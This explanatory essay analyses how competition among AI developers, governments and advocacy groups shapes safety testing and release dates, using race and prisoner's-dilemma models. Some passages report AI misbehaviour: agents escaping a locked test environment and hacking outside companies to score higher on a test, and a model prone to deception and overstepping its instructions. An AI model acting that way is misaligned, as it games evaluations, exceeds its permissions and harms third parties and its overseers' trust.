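# How the competing priorities of AI developers, governments and advocacy groups affect safety work and release dates

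## What do developers, governments and advocacy groups each want from an AI release?

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. The developers are the few companies that train them, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A release happens when a developer makes a model available outside the company. Its own staff usually work with the model before then, a stage known as internal use. A developer's safety investment is the money, staff, computing power and calendar time it spends on making the model less likely to cause harm. Of these, calendar time is the part that moves the release date.

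Developers, governments and advocacy groups all influence when a model is released. Governments can hasten or delay a release, and advocacy groups campaign to sway both governments and developers. Each group wants several things from a release, and they rank those things differently. Whether their disagreement makes releases hastier or sometimes more careful depends first on who can stop a model and when.

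### From training to release

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 2026. A developer usually publishes a system card with a model, describing how it tested the model and what it found. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers training, internal use, capability assessment and safeguards, in roughly the order a model goes through them, though the stages overlap.

During training, a developer's managers decide whether to pause. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Chief executive Sam Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

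The next stage is internal use, where a model can already do damage. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before it let staff use Claude Mythos Preview (announced in April 2026) more widely as an agent. The review checked the model's alignment, meaning whether it pursues the goals its makers intend. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most worrying behavior emerged only afterwards, while the company was monitoring internal use. A longer review might not have caught it either, because Anthropic was worried about long runs on networked machines, which are hard to reproduce in a test.

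The developer also measures the model against its safety framework, a published policy stating which capabilities require which safeguards. A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers stronger safeguards. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for AI self-improvement and for biology and chemistry (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier*, 2026). The release went ahead, but these ratings raised the amount of protection the model needed first.

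Outside testers had about three weeks with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. SecureBio, which assesses whether models could help someone misuse biology, gives the dates in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It got access on October 26, shared preliminary findings on October 30, received updated versions on November 6 and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before release. One test asked for help evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. With OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, an early version refused only 2.1% of these requests, while previous pre-release models had refused all of them. The model had refused every request with the full production safeguards on, so the fault was in a second line of defense. OpenAI still fixed it within the schedule, supplying a version that refused every request with the filters off.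 A tester in SecureBio's position has to persuade the developer to make such changes because it cannot require them.

Managers make the final decision, and they sometimes decide against a release. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but scrapped the release after the model did badly on alignment tests. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to overstep its instructions in pursuit of a task. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits the company for this but objects that a private company should not be the one deciding. Anthropic made a similar choice in the spring with Mythos Preview. According to the model's system card, Anthropic withheld general release because of the large jump in capabilities and offered the model only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity.

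The managers answer to a board. At Anthropic, a trust whose trustees have no financial interest in the company elects a majority of the directors, an unusual arrangement described in the company's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It is uncertain how much this would matter in a dispute over a release. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reads the company's rules as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

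Officials can intervene at any stage, and courts can uphold or strike down their actions. Until recently, the power to intervene was mostly theoretical in the United States. After Anthropic revealed that Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that had gone undetected in widely used software for nearly two decades, the Trump administration took on what Axios calls "an unprecedented role as industry gatekeeper".

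### Developers

Developers earn little from a finished model until they release it, and their bills are large. Anthropic took in $17 billion in its latest quarter and has committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Of that spending, $70 billion is due within twelve months. Four quarters at the latest rate would bring in $68 billion, less than the year's computing and infrastructure bill alone.

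A week of delay does not threaten Anthropic. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion before it sold any shares to the public, and CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the share sale in November raised a record $81.3 billion. Rivals put more pressure on the company than its finances do. As Mowshowitz reads the S-1 (the document a company files with the US securities regulator before first selling stock), Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to competitors unless its models come to speed up the development of their successors.

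Developers fear harm too, and some of that fear is commercial. In the same filing, Anthropic concedes that its safeguards "are incomplete" and that people have already got around them (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). It also warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). Readers disagree about how candid the filing is. Nolan suggests that these may be the wildest risk disclosures ever from a company going public, while Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic downplays both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. Companies have a legal motive to list every risk they can think of, so the list is weak evidence of what Anthropic would give up to avoid those risks.

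Anthropic's legal form pushes somewhat in the other direction. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) raised the possibility that some investors would value the stock lower because of this. There was little sign of that when the shares opened 34% above the offer price.

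Developers also want to keep their researchers, who may leave for the leader if their company falls behind or quit if they think it is hurrying recklessly. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, left the company in 2026 and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon's account of the danger but maintained that the company was trying its best. That same week, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing at full speed "for much longer". Three days earlier, his company had released GPT-6 Astra, which it promoted as a "generational leap". Axios reported these events in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. They show why it is hard to say what a company like OpenAI wants, since the people who sell the model,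 the people who study its failures and the shareholders may each want a different release date.

### Governments

A government wants economic growth, military advantage and protection for the public, and a powerful model affects all three. Growth and rivalry with China are both reasons to move quickly. Axios estimates that roughly 40% of the US stock market now depends on expectations about AI, and Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Yet Altman says he has discussed the need to slow down with White House officials, and the administration, though it rejects a pause, became a gatekeeper after Mythos.

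Military priorities have led to the most open dispute. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused because it objected to mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump announced a ban on Anthropic's products across the federal government, and the Pentagon designated the company a "supply-chain risk". A federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, finding that the government had retaliated against it in breach of the First Amendment. In September a divided appeals panel upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The dispute, which Nolan recounts, is about terms of use and not a release date, but it shows a government department penalizing a developer for a limit that the developer regarded as a safeguard.

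Legislators in some states, including Massachusetts, have considered requiring outside safety audits, while the federal administration has largely resisted binding rules. A developer deciding how long to test may therefore hear from one official that testing is a duty and from another that delay helps China.

### Advocacy groups

Advocacy groups have little in common. Those that campaign on catastrophic risks, such as mass casualties or human extinction, mostly want the strongest models released later or not at all. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, made the best-known early demand of this kind in an open letter asking all developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

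Other groups would gain little from a six-month pause. Child-safety groups care about what a chatbot tells a fourteen-year-old, and even a model well behind the frontier can give harmful answers. Consumer groups focus on privacy, price and honest advertising. Groups concerned with jobs care about how fast employers adopt AI, which depends only partly on the release date. Supporters of open models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, want wide access. Many catastrophic-risk campaigners oppose this because nobody can recall a model once copies are in circulation.

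A company can support a rule in public while funding groups that oppose it. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, accused technology companies in general of doing this and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat audit proposals in Massachusetts and elsewhere. Axios reports that OpenAI, in reply, says it is working on safeguards that governments do not yet require, including a formal policy for reporting serious incidents to the public. Both statements can be true, because a company may prefer rules that it writes for itself and can revise.

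Some people at AI companies also campaign on AI policy. By the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition urging the US government to back an international way to slow AI development. They said no company could realistically slow down alone. Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording.

### Why a developer left to itself may delay too little

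An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on someone other than the decider. A factory that empties its waste into a river saves money, and the town downstream pays to clean its water. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, similarly complains that the company describes at length what could go wrong for shareholders and says little about everyone else. A prospectus is meant for investors, but a developer's own accounts also contain little about the effects on others.

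In an invented example, each week of delay costs a developer $90 million in lost profit. The first week of extra testing prevents $800 million of expected harm, and each further week prevents half as much as the one before. If the developer had to pay for all the harm, it would test for four weeks, because the fourth week prevents $100 million of harm and the fifth only $50 million. If it had to pay for only a quarter of the harm, it would stop after two weeks, because a third would save it only $50 million. Even a careful developer would stop early under these conditions, because it bears the full cost of waiting but receives only a quarter of the benefit.

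The example leaves out the users, who also lose something while they wait. Suppose the delay costs them $270 million a week on top of the developer's $90 million. Society as a whole should then stop after two weeks, exactly when the developer does. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, derive the general condition for a single firm. Write *H* for the total harm, *L* for the part the firm must pay, *S* for the benefit to consumers beyond what they pay, and *π* for profit. The firm's preferred timing matches society's only if

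(*H* − *L*) / *L* = *S* / *π*.

A developer will release at the right time only if its share of the harm equals its share of the benefit. If its share of the harm is smaller, it will release too early, and if it is larger, it will wait too long. For a catastrophe, releasing too early looks much more likely, because a company cannot pay out more than its assets and insurance cover. The larger the disaster, the smaller the fraction of the harm the developer bears.

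### When disagreement counts as an obstacle

Adding a second developer to the one considered so far introduces first-mover advantage, the lasting gain from releasing before rivals. For example, the first café to open beside a new railway station wins regulars who stay when another opens across the road. AI developers may similarly gain from early users' data, models that help build the next model, and customers who find switching troublesome.

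It can also create a bad equilibrium, in which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. When the front rows at a concert stand up, everyone behind them stands too. Anyone who sits down alone sees nothing, though everyone would see just as well, and be more comfortable, if they all sat. The employees who signed the petition describe their companies' position in similar terms. Economists call it a race to the bottom when each developer lowers its safety standard because the others might.

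Divergent priorities are an obstacle if they lead to less safety investment, or an earlier release, than the same parties would have chosen together. Choi and colleagues make a similar comparison, between the release dates of two competing firms and the dates that would maximize the firms' joint profit. Competing firms may release earlier than those dates, or they may release later because each hopes the other will go first and discover whether the technology is safe.

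A fast release or a public quarrel therefore proves nothing by itself. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra only four days after SecureBio's final report, but that is evidence of competitive pressure only if OpenAI would have taken longer without rivals. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is modest evidence against such pressure, since OpenAI had the same rivals and stopped anyway. Nobody can observe the joint choice directly, so the evidence has to come from internal records that list a competitor's launch as the reason for a shorter test, changes in safety budgets as competition tightens, and experiments that add or remove a rival.

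The release date also depends on who takes part in the hypothetical negotiation. Two developers that chose a date to maximize their joint profit would still ignore harm to people outside the agreement. Including governments and advocacy groups would probably move the date later, but only up to a point, because some of them would represent patients and workers who stand to gain from the model.

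## Why might competing developers test less and release sooner?

Suppose two developers compete for a market worth 100 to the winner. Each has a nearly finished model and must either test it fully or rush it out. If they make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one rushes, it wins 80% of the time. Each rushed release carries an independent 10% chance of a disaster that would destroy the prize for both. The table gives a developer's expected payoff.

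| | Rival tests | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer tests** | 50 | 18 |
| **Developer rushes** | 72 | 40.5 |

If the prize is worth 100, a developer that rushes alone has an 80% chance of winning it, and the prize survives 90% of the time, so that developer can expect 72 on average and its rival 18. If both rush, the prize survives only 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), and each can expect half of 81, or 40.5.

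A developer does better by rushing whatever its rival does: it gets 72 instead of 50 if the rival tests, and 40.5 instead of 18 if the rival rushes. So both rush, and each gets 40.5 when it could have had 50 if both had tested. They also face a 19% chance of a disaster that neither wanted. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even if no one is reckless or misjudges the danger.

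In this game, developers rush more because they are competing for the prize than because they can ignore part of the harm. When a developer switches from testing to rushing against a rival that is already rushing, its chance of winning rises from 20% to 50%. That gain is worth 27, and the rival loses the same amount. The switch also adds a second 10% danger, with an expected loss of 9, of which the developer bears only half. It would still rush if it bore the full 9, because it would gain 27. It would not rush if rushing did not improve its chance of winning.

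The result depends on the numbers chosen, and if the risk is high enough, rushing is no longer the best response to a rival that tests. People also disagree about whether the real payoffs look like this. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) finds a prisoner's dilemma in the usual argument for racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at or above human level. But it disputes the payoffs in that argument, contending that racing may bring the winner less than supporters expect and that it makes opponents more likely to race too. If the winner does gain less, the 72 in the table may be too high.

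### Trading safety for speed

Much of the later theory extends or challenges the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety level, always wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

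Success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who builds the AI, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad to the team as a disaster.

The number *μ* measures how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. If *μ* is 10, a team gains one point by abandoning every precaution, while differences in skill can be worth up to ten points. If *μ* is close to zero, skipping precautions almost entirely determines who wins the race, and in equilibrium no team takes any.

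The simplest case is one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. This is less odd than it sounds, because a team may know its budget and staff without knowing how hard the problem is. Suppose one of *n* identical teams lowers its safety level by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s* × *e*. On the other side, its AI is now more dangerous by *ε*, which matters only if the team wins, and that happens one time in *n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

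*se* / *μ* = 1 / *n*, which gives *s* = *μ* / (*en*).

Every team chooses complete safety if *μ* is at least *en*, the level of enmity times the number of teams. With *μ* = 1, two bitter rivals choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five bitter rivals, it is 80%. Halving the enmity makes the two teams completely safe but only lowers the risk for the five to 60%.

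Adding teams does harm here because each team becomes less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own missing precautions, but the advantage it gains from skipping a precaution stays the same.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that the race can become more dangerous when teams know their own or each other's capabilities. For two bitter rivals with *μ* = 2, the paper's formulas give no risk if neither team knows any capabilities, a 33% risk if each knows only its own, and a 42% risk if each knows both. A team that learns it is weak takes more risks because it has little other hope of winning. When all capabilities are public, the leader has to reduce its safety precautions whenever the runner-up is close behind. With low enmity and a low *μ*, however, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge.

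The result also depends on the rule that the highest score always wins, however small the lead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, a later study of rival states, finds that when states learn about a competitor's capability, they compete less if they are far apart and cut more corners if they are close. The calming effect matters more when a small lead is less decisive. AI developers publish test scores with almost every release, and the 2013 model is not a good enough reason to conclude that they should stop.

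A larger gap in the model is that it leaves out timing. Teams choose a safety level once, and then one team wins. That can explain why a developer would skimp on precautions, but to explain an early release date, a model has to let developers wait.

### Releasing before the tests are finished

Choi and colleagues analyze a game in which two firms each have an AI product that may be unsafe. Each firm can release its product in the first period or the second. An unsafe product does damage as soon as it is released, and the firm then pays its share of the harm and withdraws the product. A firm that waits spends the first period testing. The test never flags a safe product, but it may miss an unsafe one. The two products tend to be safe or unsafe together, because AI developers build on similar methods. A firm that releases a safe product first keeps more than half the market when its rival follows.

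The following example applies their formulas to invented numbers. A safe product earns 100 per period for a firm that has the market to itself, and an unsafe one costs its maker 100. There is a 55% chance that both products have a fault; otherwise, neither does. Testing always finds the fault. Releasing in the first period therefore loses 10 on average (45 − 55) and reveals nothing that a test would not. The firms would earn the most in total by waiting, but whether they wait depends on how much of the market the first mover keeps. The table gives expected profits per firm over both periods.

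| First mover's later market share | Both wait | Releases alone | Waits while rival releases | Both release | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 22.5 | 26 | 9 | 17.5 | Both release |
| 70% | 22.5 | 21.5 | 13.5 | 17.5 | Either both wait or both release |
| 60% | 22.5 | 17 | 18 | 17.5 | Both wait |

The top row is another prisoner's dilemma. Each firm releases early whatever the other does, so each earns 17.5 instead of the 22.5 it would have earned if both had waited. Choi and colleagues classify this as a race to the bottom.

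The middle row is different because a firm that trusts its rival to wait will also wait. A firm that expects its rival to release does better to release too, with a payoff of 17.5 rather than 13.5. This is partly because two firms that release together split the first-period loss, so each loses half as much as it would by releasing alone. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by fear of missing out. The products and market are the same in the good and bad outcomes and only the firms' expectations differ, so a false rumor of a rival's launch could be enough to start the race.

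A race to the bottom is more likely when competing products are similar. If their faults tend to occur together, a firm with a safe product will usually face a rival whose product is also safe. The two firms therefore compete more often in the second period, and an early lead is profitable when they do. Developers have more to gain from releasing first as their methods become more alike, even if nothing else about their business changes.

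Competition can also delay a release. Suppose the chance of a shared fault rises to 60%, the test catches only 80% of faults, and the first mover keeps 60% of the market. A public release now reveals whether both products are safe, which testing cannot do. Together, the firms would earn 20 if at least one released early and 18.4 if both waited. But a firm that releases first alone earns only 4, while its rival waits to see whether the product is safe before following, and earns 16. Each firm earns 9.2 if both wait, so neither goes first.

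Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry, and it is a failure from the firms' point of view. They also show that if the harm to society is large enough, and the second period doesn't count for much more than the first, society does best when neither firm releases early. In that case, the firms' reluctance to go first costs them money but protects the public from the risks of an early release.

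How competition distorts release decisions depends partly on how dangerous the product is. Choi and colleagues examine a case in which a fault costs a firm as much as a safe product earns it per period, and the two periods count equally. As the probability of a fault rises from one half, the typical problem changes from a race to the bottom to too much waiting. Above about 73%, competition makes no difference because no firm would release early anyway. Those probabilities look very high for a commercial product, but they depend on the assumed liability. If a fault cost a firm nine times what a safe product earned, an untested release would lose money on average once the chance of a fault passed 10%.

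Choi and colleagues make two doubtful assumptions. The first is that a firm can end the harm from an unsafe product by withdrawing it. That may be roughly right for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but it is wrong for a model whose parameters thousands of people have already downloaded, or for one that has escaped its developer's control. The second is that the first firm to release gains an advantage, and most of their result depends on this. They acknowledge work by Hagiu and Wright, who argue that the benefit from early users' data may be weak where rivals can get the same data or where learning soon levels off. If that is usually the case in AI, the bottom row of the table is closer to the truth than the top one.

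Their game also leaves out how much firms spend on safety and covers only the timing of releases. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), a preliminary draft, also covers only timing. In its model, firms can choose any release date, and their AI models get better and safer the longer they wait. Qi splits the damage from early release into the part that even a monopolist would cause and the part that comes from the fear of losing the larger market share to a rival. Some of the haste would therefore remain even without competitors.

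### How much of the race comes from the prize?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to measure the two parts. Gan follows three developers through what he calls the takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate the engineering work of building AI and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer decides what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable.

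The danger grows as the models improve. Some of it comes from having a powerful model in use, so it accumulates each month. The rest comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces the danger at every later stage. Going slower therefore means that developers know more about safety when they reach each level of capability, but also that they spend more months exposed at each level. In Gan's main scenario, the benefit of going slower is about four times as large as the harm at racing speed.

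In a race among three developers, a catastrophe at any one of them wipes out all three. If none occurs, one developer wins a commercial prize, and arriving early improves a developer's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it. A developer with a one-year lead over both rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with 33% when all three are level.

Gan then asks how much a month of delay must improve safety before a developer will accept it. He measures safety by cumulative hazard, the monthly danger added up over the whole period. A cumulative hazard of *H* means a probability of catastrophe of 1 − *e*^(−*H*), where *e* is now the mathematical constant 2.718, so a hazard of 1.39 corresponds to 75%. A requirement of "1%" means the month of delay must reduce *H* by 0.01.

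A common rule, by comparison, limits every competing developer at the same time. Here it sets one research share for all three, chosen to maximize their joint payoff. They then arrive at the same time, so delay doesn't change anyone's odds of winning the prize and only postpones the payoff. With a monthly discount rate *r* of 0.25%, the three accept any month of delay that reduces the hazard by at least 0.25%.

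A racing developer demands far more. It counts only the damage to its own stake, which Gan sets at one third of the hazard that its speed adds. The benefit it sees from slowing down is therefore three times too small, and it asks for three times the reduction, or 0.75%. It would also lose ground in the contest. For *N* developers, the full requirement is

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*,

where *π* is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain (one half) and *κ* measures how strongly the prize depends on arriving early (0.075 per month). The second term comes to 7.5%, so a racing developer rejects any month of delay that reduces the hazard by less than about 8.3%. That is 33 times what the common rule requires.

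| Forces at work | Hazard reduction required per month of delay | Computing power spent on capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and hazard externality (racing) | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| Contest only | 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |

The hazard externality is the danger that a developer's speed adds for the others. In Gan's model, racing developers get through the takeoff period in 18 months, and a common rule would extend it to 69 months. The rule nearly stops capability research. Progress continues because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so even a small fraction of it eventually becomes enough to make substantial progress.

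Removing both the contest for the prize and the externality lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 6%, but the contest's share of that reduction depends on which is removed first. If the contest is removed first, the probability falls to 12%, which is 91% of the total reduction. If the externality is removed first, the probability falls to 33%, and the contest accounts only for the remaining drop to 6%, or 39% of the total. The contest's average share over both orders is 65%.

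The answer depends on the order because the two forces multiply each other. A developer that counts only a third of the danger behaves as if every benefit of speed, including better odds of winning the race, were three times as large. Removing either force makes the other's effect much smaller, so it makes little sense to ask which one causes the race.

None of these figures is an estimate of real developers or risks. The 18 months, the 75% and the three companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability research, then chose the value of *κ* that produced this result. That choice largely builds a powerful contest into the model. Impatience and the externality together account for a requirement of 0.75%, but racing at the assumed speed needs 8.3%, and only the contest can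 supply the difference in this model. The model still shows that if developers would really go that fast in the face of that much danger, impatience and indifference to others' losses are not enough to explain it.

The conclusion weakens as the assumed danger falls. When Gan set the probability of catastrophe at full speed to 25%, the contest explained 69% of the gap if removed first, 20% if removed second and 44% on average, so the externality became the larger part. At 15%, the contest explained only 35% even when removed first, and at about 12% it explained nothing. When the danger is that low, a month of delay adds so little safety that developers would hurry even without a prize to compete for.

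The surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites have medians of 5 to 10%. He reasonably argues that the probability should be higher for a full-speed takeoff than in a general estimate that includes slower ones. But anyone who thinks the survey figures are about right even at full speed should disregard the 91%.

Gan's baseline model is also of little use for studying testing, because it fixes safety research at 5% of each developer's computing power. Developers can hurry but cannot choose to be less careful. Gan fixed the share because his developers earn nothing from serving customers before the end of the takeoff period. If they could choose, they would move all the customers' computing power into safety research, which no real company would do. Speed still reduces safety in the model, but only because it leaves less calendar time for knowledge to accumulate.

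The common rule isn't ideal for society, because it doesn't account for users or anyone else outside the industry. The developers also choose their speed only once, whereas the firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) can respond to each other during the race.

### More competitors, and a disaster that hits everyone

In Gan's model, developers race harder when there are more of them. Two developers would use 11% of their computing power for capability research, three would use 50%, and four would use 95%, the most the model allows. The probability of catastrophe rises from 53% with two developers to 75% with three and 81% with four. Each additional developer gives the others one more rival to take the prize from and reduces the share of the danger that each of them counts as its own.

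Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar result with a different argument in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous. More competition can still bring customers better products and lower prices, as is usually expected, but those customers may also bear the consequences of skipped tests.

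In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, however, extra teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. At *μ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, their formulas give a 3% risk with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams cut corners on safety here, and a weak team rarely comes first in a crowded field. Gan's result also depends on an assumption, that the industry's total danger stays constant when a developer joins, provided everyone keeps the same pace. If each developer instead adds a fixed amount of danger, each may slow down as others enter, although the total risk still rises in his calculations for one to five developers.

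Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that firms can expect to gain from building AGI only up to a critical market size. Above that size, they keep racing even though they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good. In an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's policy school, Dziuda says they do so "because other firms are racing." A firm that drops out would suffer from a rival's disaster anyway, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. According to the article, this may help explain why heads of AI companies warn the public about the technology while spending billions on building it. Their warnings are compatible with their spending, though this doesn't prove that they are sincere.

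Suppose that, in the two-developer game from the beginning, each developer loses a further 1,000 if there is a disaster, and the rival is already rushing. Suppose too that a second rushed model would not add to the 10% danger, because one is enough to cause any disaster that is going to happen. The expected further loss is then 100 whether a developer tests or rushes, so testing yields 18 − 100 = −82 and rushing yields 45 − 100 = −55. Both developers would prefer that nobody had started, but rushing is still the better choice. It would still be better by 27 if the damage were a million, because the same loss is subtracted from both results.

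*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives a general version of this result, in which the size of the catastrophe has no effect on when competitors deploy. The paper combines it with a finding by Growiec and Prettner that people become more impatient as the risk of extinction rises, and so invest less in preventing extinction. In Gan's formula, greater impatience means a higher *r*, and with three developers the racing requirement rises by three times any increase in *r*.

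The size of the disaster cancels out only if the developer believes the danger will be the same whether or not it joins in, a belief every developer has reason to find convenient. Under the original assumption, the second rushed model adds a 10% danger of its own, so the size of the disaster matters again, and rushing benefits the developer only if the further damage to it is below 250. A company that says "someone else will build it anyway" may be right, but to justify rushing however large the disaster might be, it also has to show that its own model adds nothing to the risk.

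## When would competing developers slow down of their own accord?

In the two-developer game, both developers rush when each rushed release carries a 10% chance of disaster. The table shows a developer's expected payoff at that risk and at two higher risks, with everything else unchanged.

| Risk per rushed release | Both test | Rushes alone | Tests while rival rushes | Both rush | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
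| 10% | 50 | 72 | 18 | 40.5 | Both rush |
| 40% | 50 | 48 | 12 | 18 | Both test, or both rush |
| 70% | 50 | 24 | 6 | 4.5 | Both test |

At 40%, a developer does slightly better by testing if its rival tests (50 against 48), but better by rushing if its rival rushes (18 against 12). There are therefore two equilibria, one in which both developers test and one in which both rush. At 70%, testing is better whatever the rival does.

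To find the risk levels at which the better choice changes, call the risk *d*. Against a rival that tests, rushing yields 80(1 − *d*) and testing yields 50, so the two are equal when *d* is 37.5%. Against a rival that rushes, rushing yields 50(1 − *d*)² and testing yields 20(1 − *d*), so the two are equal when 1 − *d* is 0.4, or *d* is 60%.

When the risk is between 37.5% and 60%, a developer's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. At 40%, it should test only if it is at least 75% sure that its rival will. At 50%, it needs to be only 20% sure. Game theorists call this an assurance game because each developer will test if it is sure enough that the other will. Below 37.5%, a developer gains by rushing even if it fully trusts its rival to test, so only a penalty or a binding rule would stop it. At a risk of 37%, both would still rush, and the combined chance of disaster would be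 60%.

The lines are this high because each developer loses only its chance of the prize in a disaster. If each also lost an amount *F*, the lines would move to 30/(80 + *F*) and 30/(50 + *F*). They would be about 17% and 20% if *F* equaled the prize of 100, and just under 3% if *F* were 1,000. This still assumes that a second rushed model adds a danger of its own.

Some developers have suggested that they would slow down if their competitors did too. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, was asked if he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said he would prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, infer that each firm would like to slow down only if its rivals do. That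 preference fits both the 10% game and the 40% game, since in each game both developers would rather that both tested. Amodei's concern with enforcement suggests that he thinks the real situation is closer to the 10% game.

### Keeping pace with safety

Real developers can change speed as they go and react to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, who also wrote *Racing to Ruin*, model two firms that can each choose any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed) at every moment. The model also has a safety threshold, which represents the level of capability that alignment research and public institutions can cope with. This threshold rises at a fixed speed *g*, which is slower than full speed.

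There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster may strike at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard (the rate at which disasters strike) can grow with the gap between capability and safety. A firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate *β* with its rival's.

A firm that races goes at full speed forever. Under pacing, two level firms advance together along the threshold. If one is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader decides whether to wait.

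For example, suppose that a year of full-speed development adds 20% to a firm's own profit and takes 12% from its rival's. Suppose also that the threshold rises at half of full speed and that the hazard is the same at any distance above it. If both firms race instead of pacing, each makes an extra half-year of full-speed progress each year. This adds 10% to its own profit, while its rival's extra progress takes away 6%, for a net gain of 4% a year. Racing together is therefore more profitable than pacing together if the hazard is below 4% a year.

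The upper limit comes from a firm that is ahead of a rival that never slows down. While it leads, it alone determines how far the frontier is above the threshold. By slowing to the threshold's speed for a while, it gives up 10% of profit growth a year and removes the hazard. That is worth doing if the hazard is above 10%. Writing *λ* for the hazard, the general conditions are:

| Hazard per year in the example | General condition | What can be an equilibrium |
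|---|---|---|
| Below 4% | *λ* < (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Racing, but not lasting pacing |
| 4% to 10% | Between the two limits | Either racing or pacing |
| Above 10% | *λ* > (1 − *g*)*α* | Pacing, but not unconditional racing |

If the hazard grows with the gap, *λ* is then an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would make racing as profitable as it is under the growing hazard.

When the hazard is low, both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so neither would want an agreement to pace, and the case is not a prisoner's dilemma. The model includes only the firms' own lost profits, so the objection to racing comes from everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms that took wider losses into account would pace more readily.

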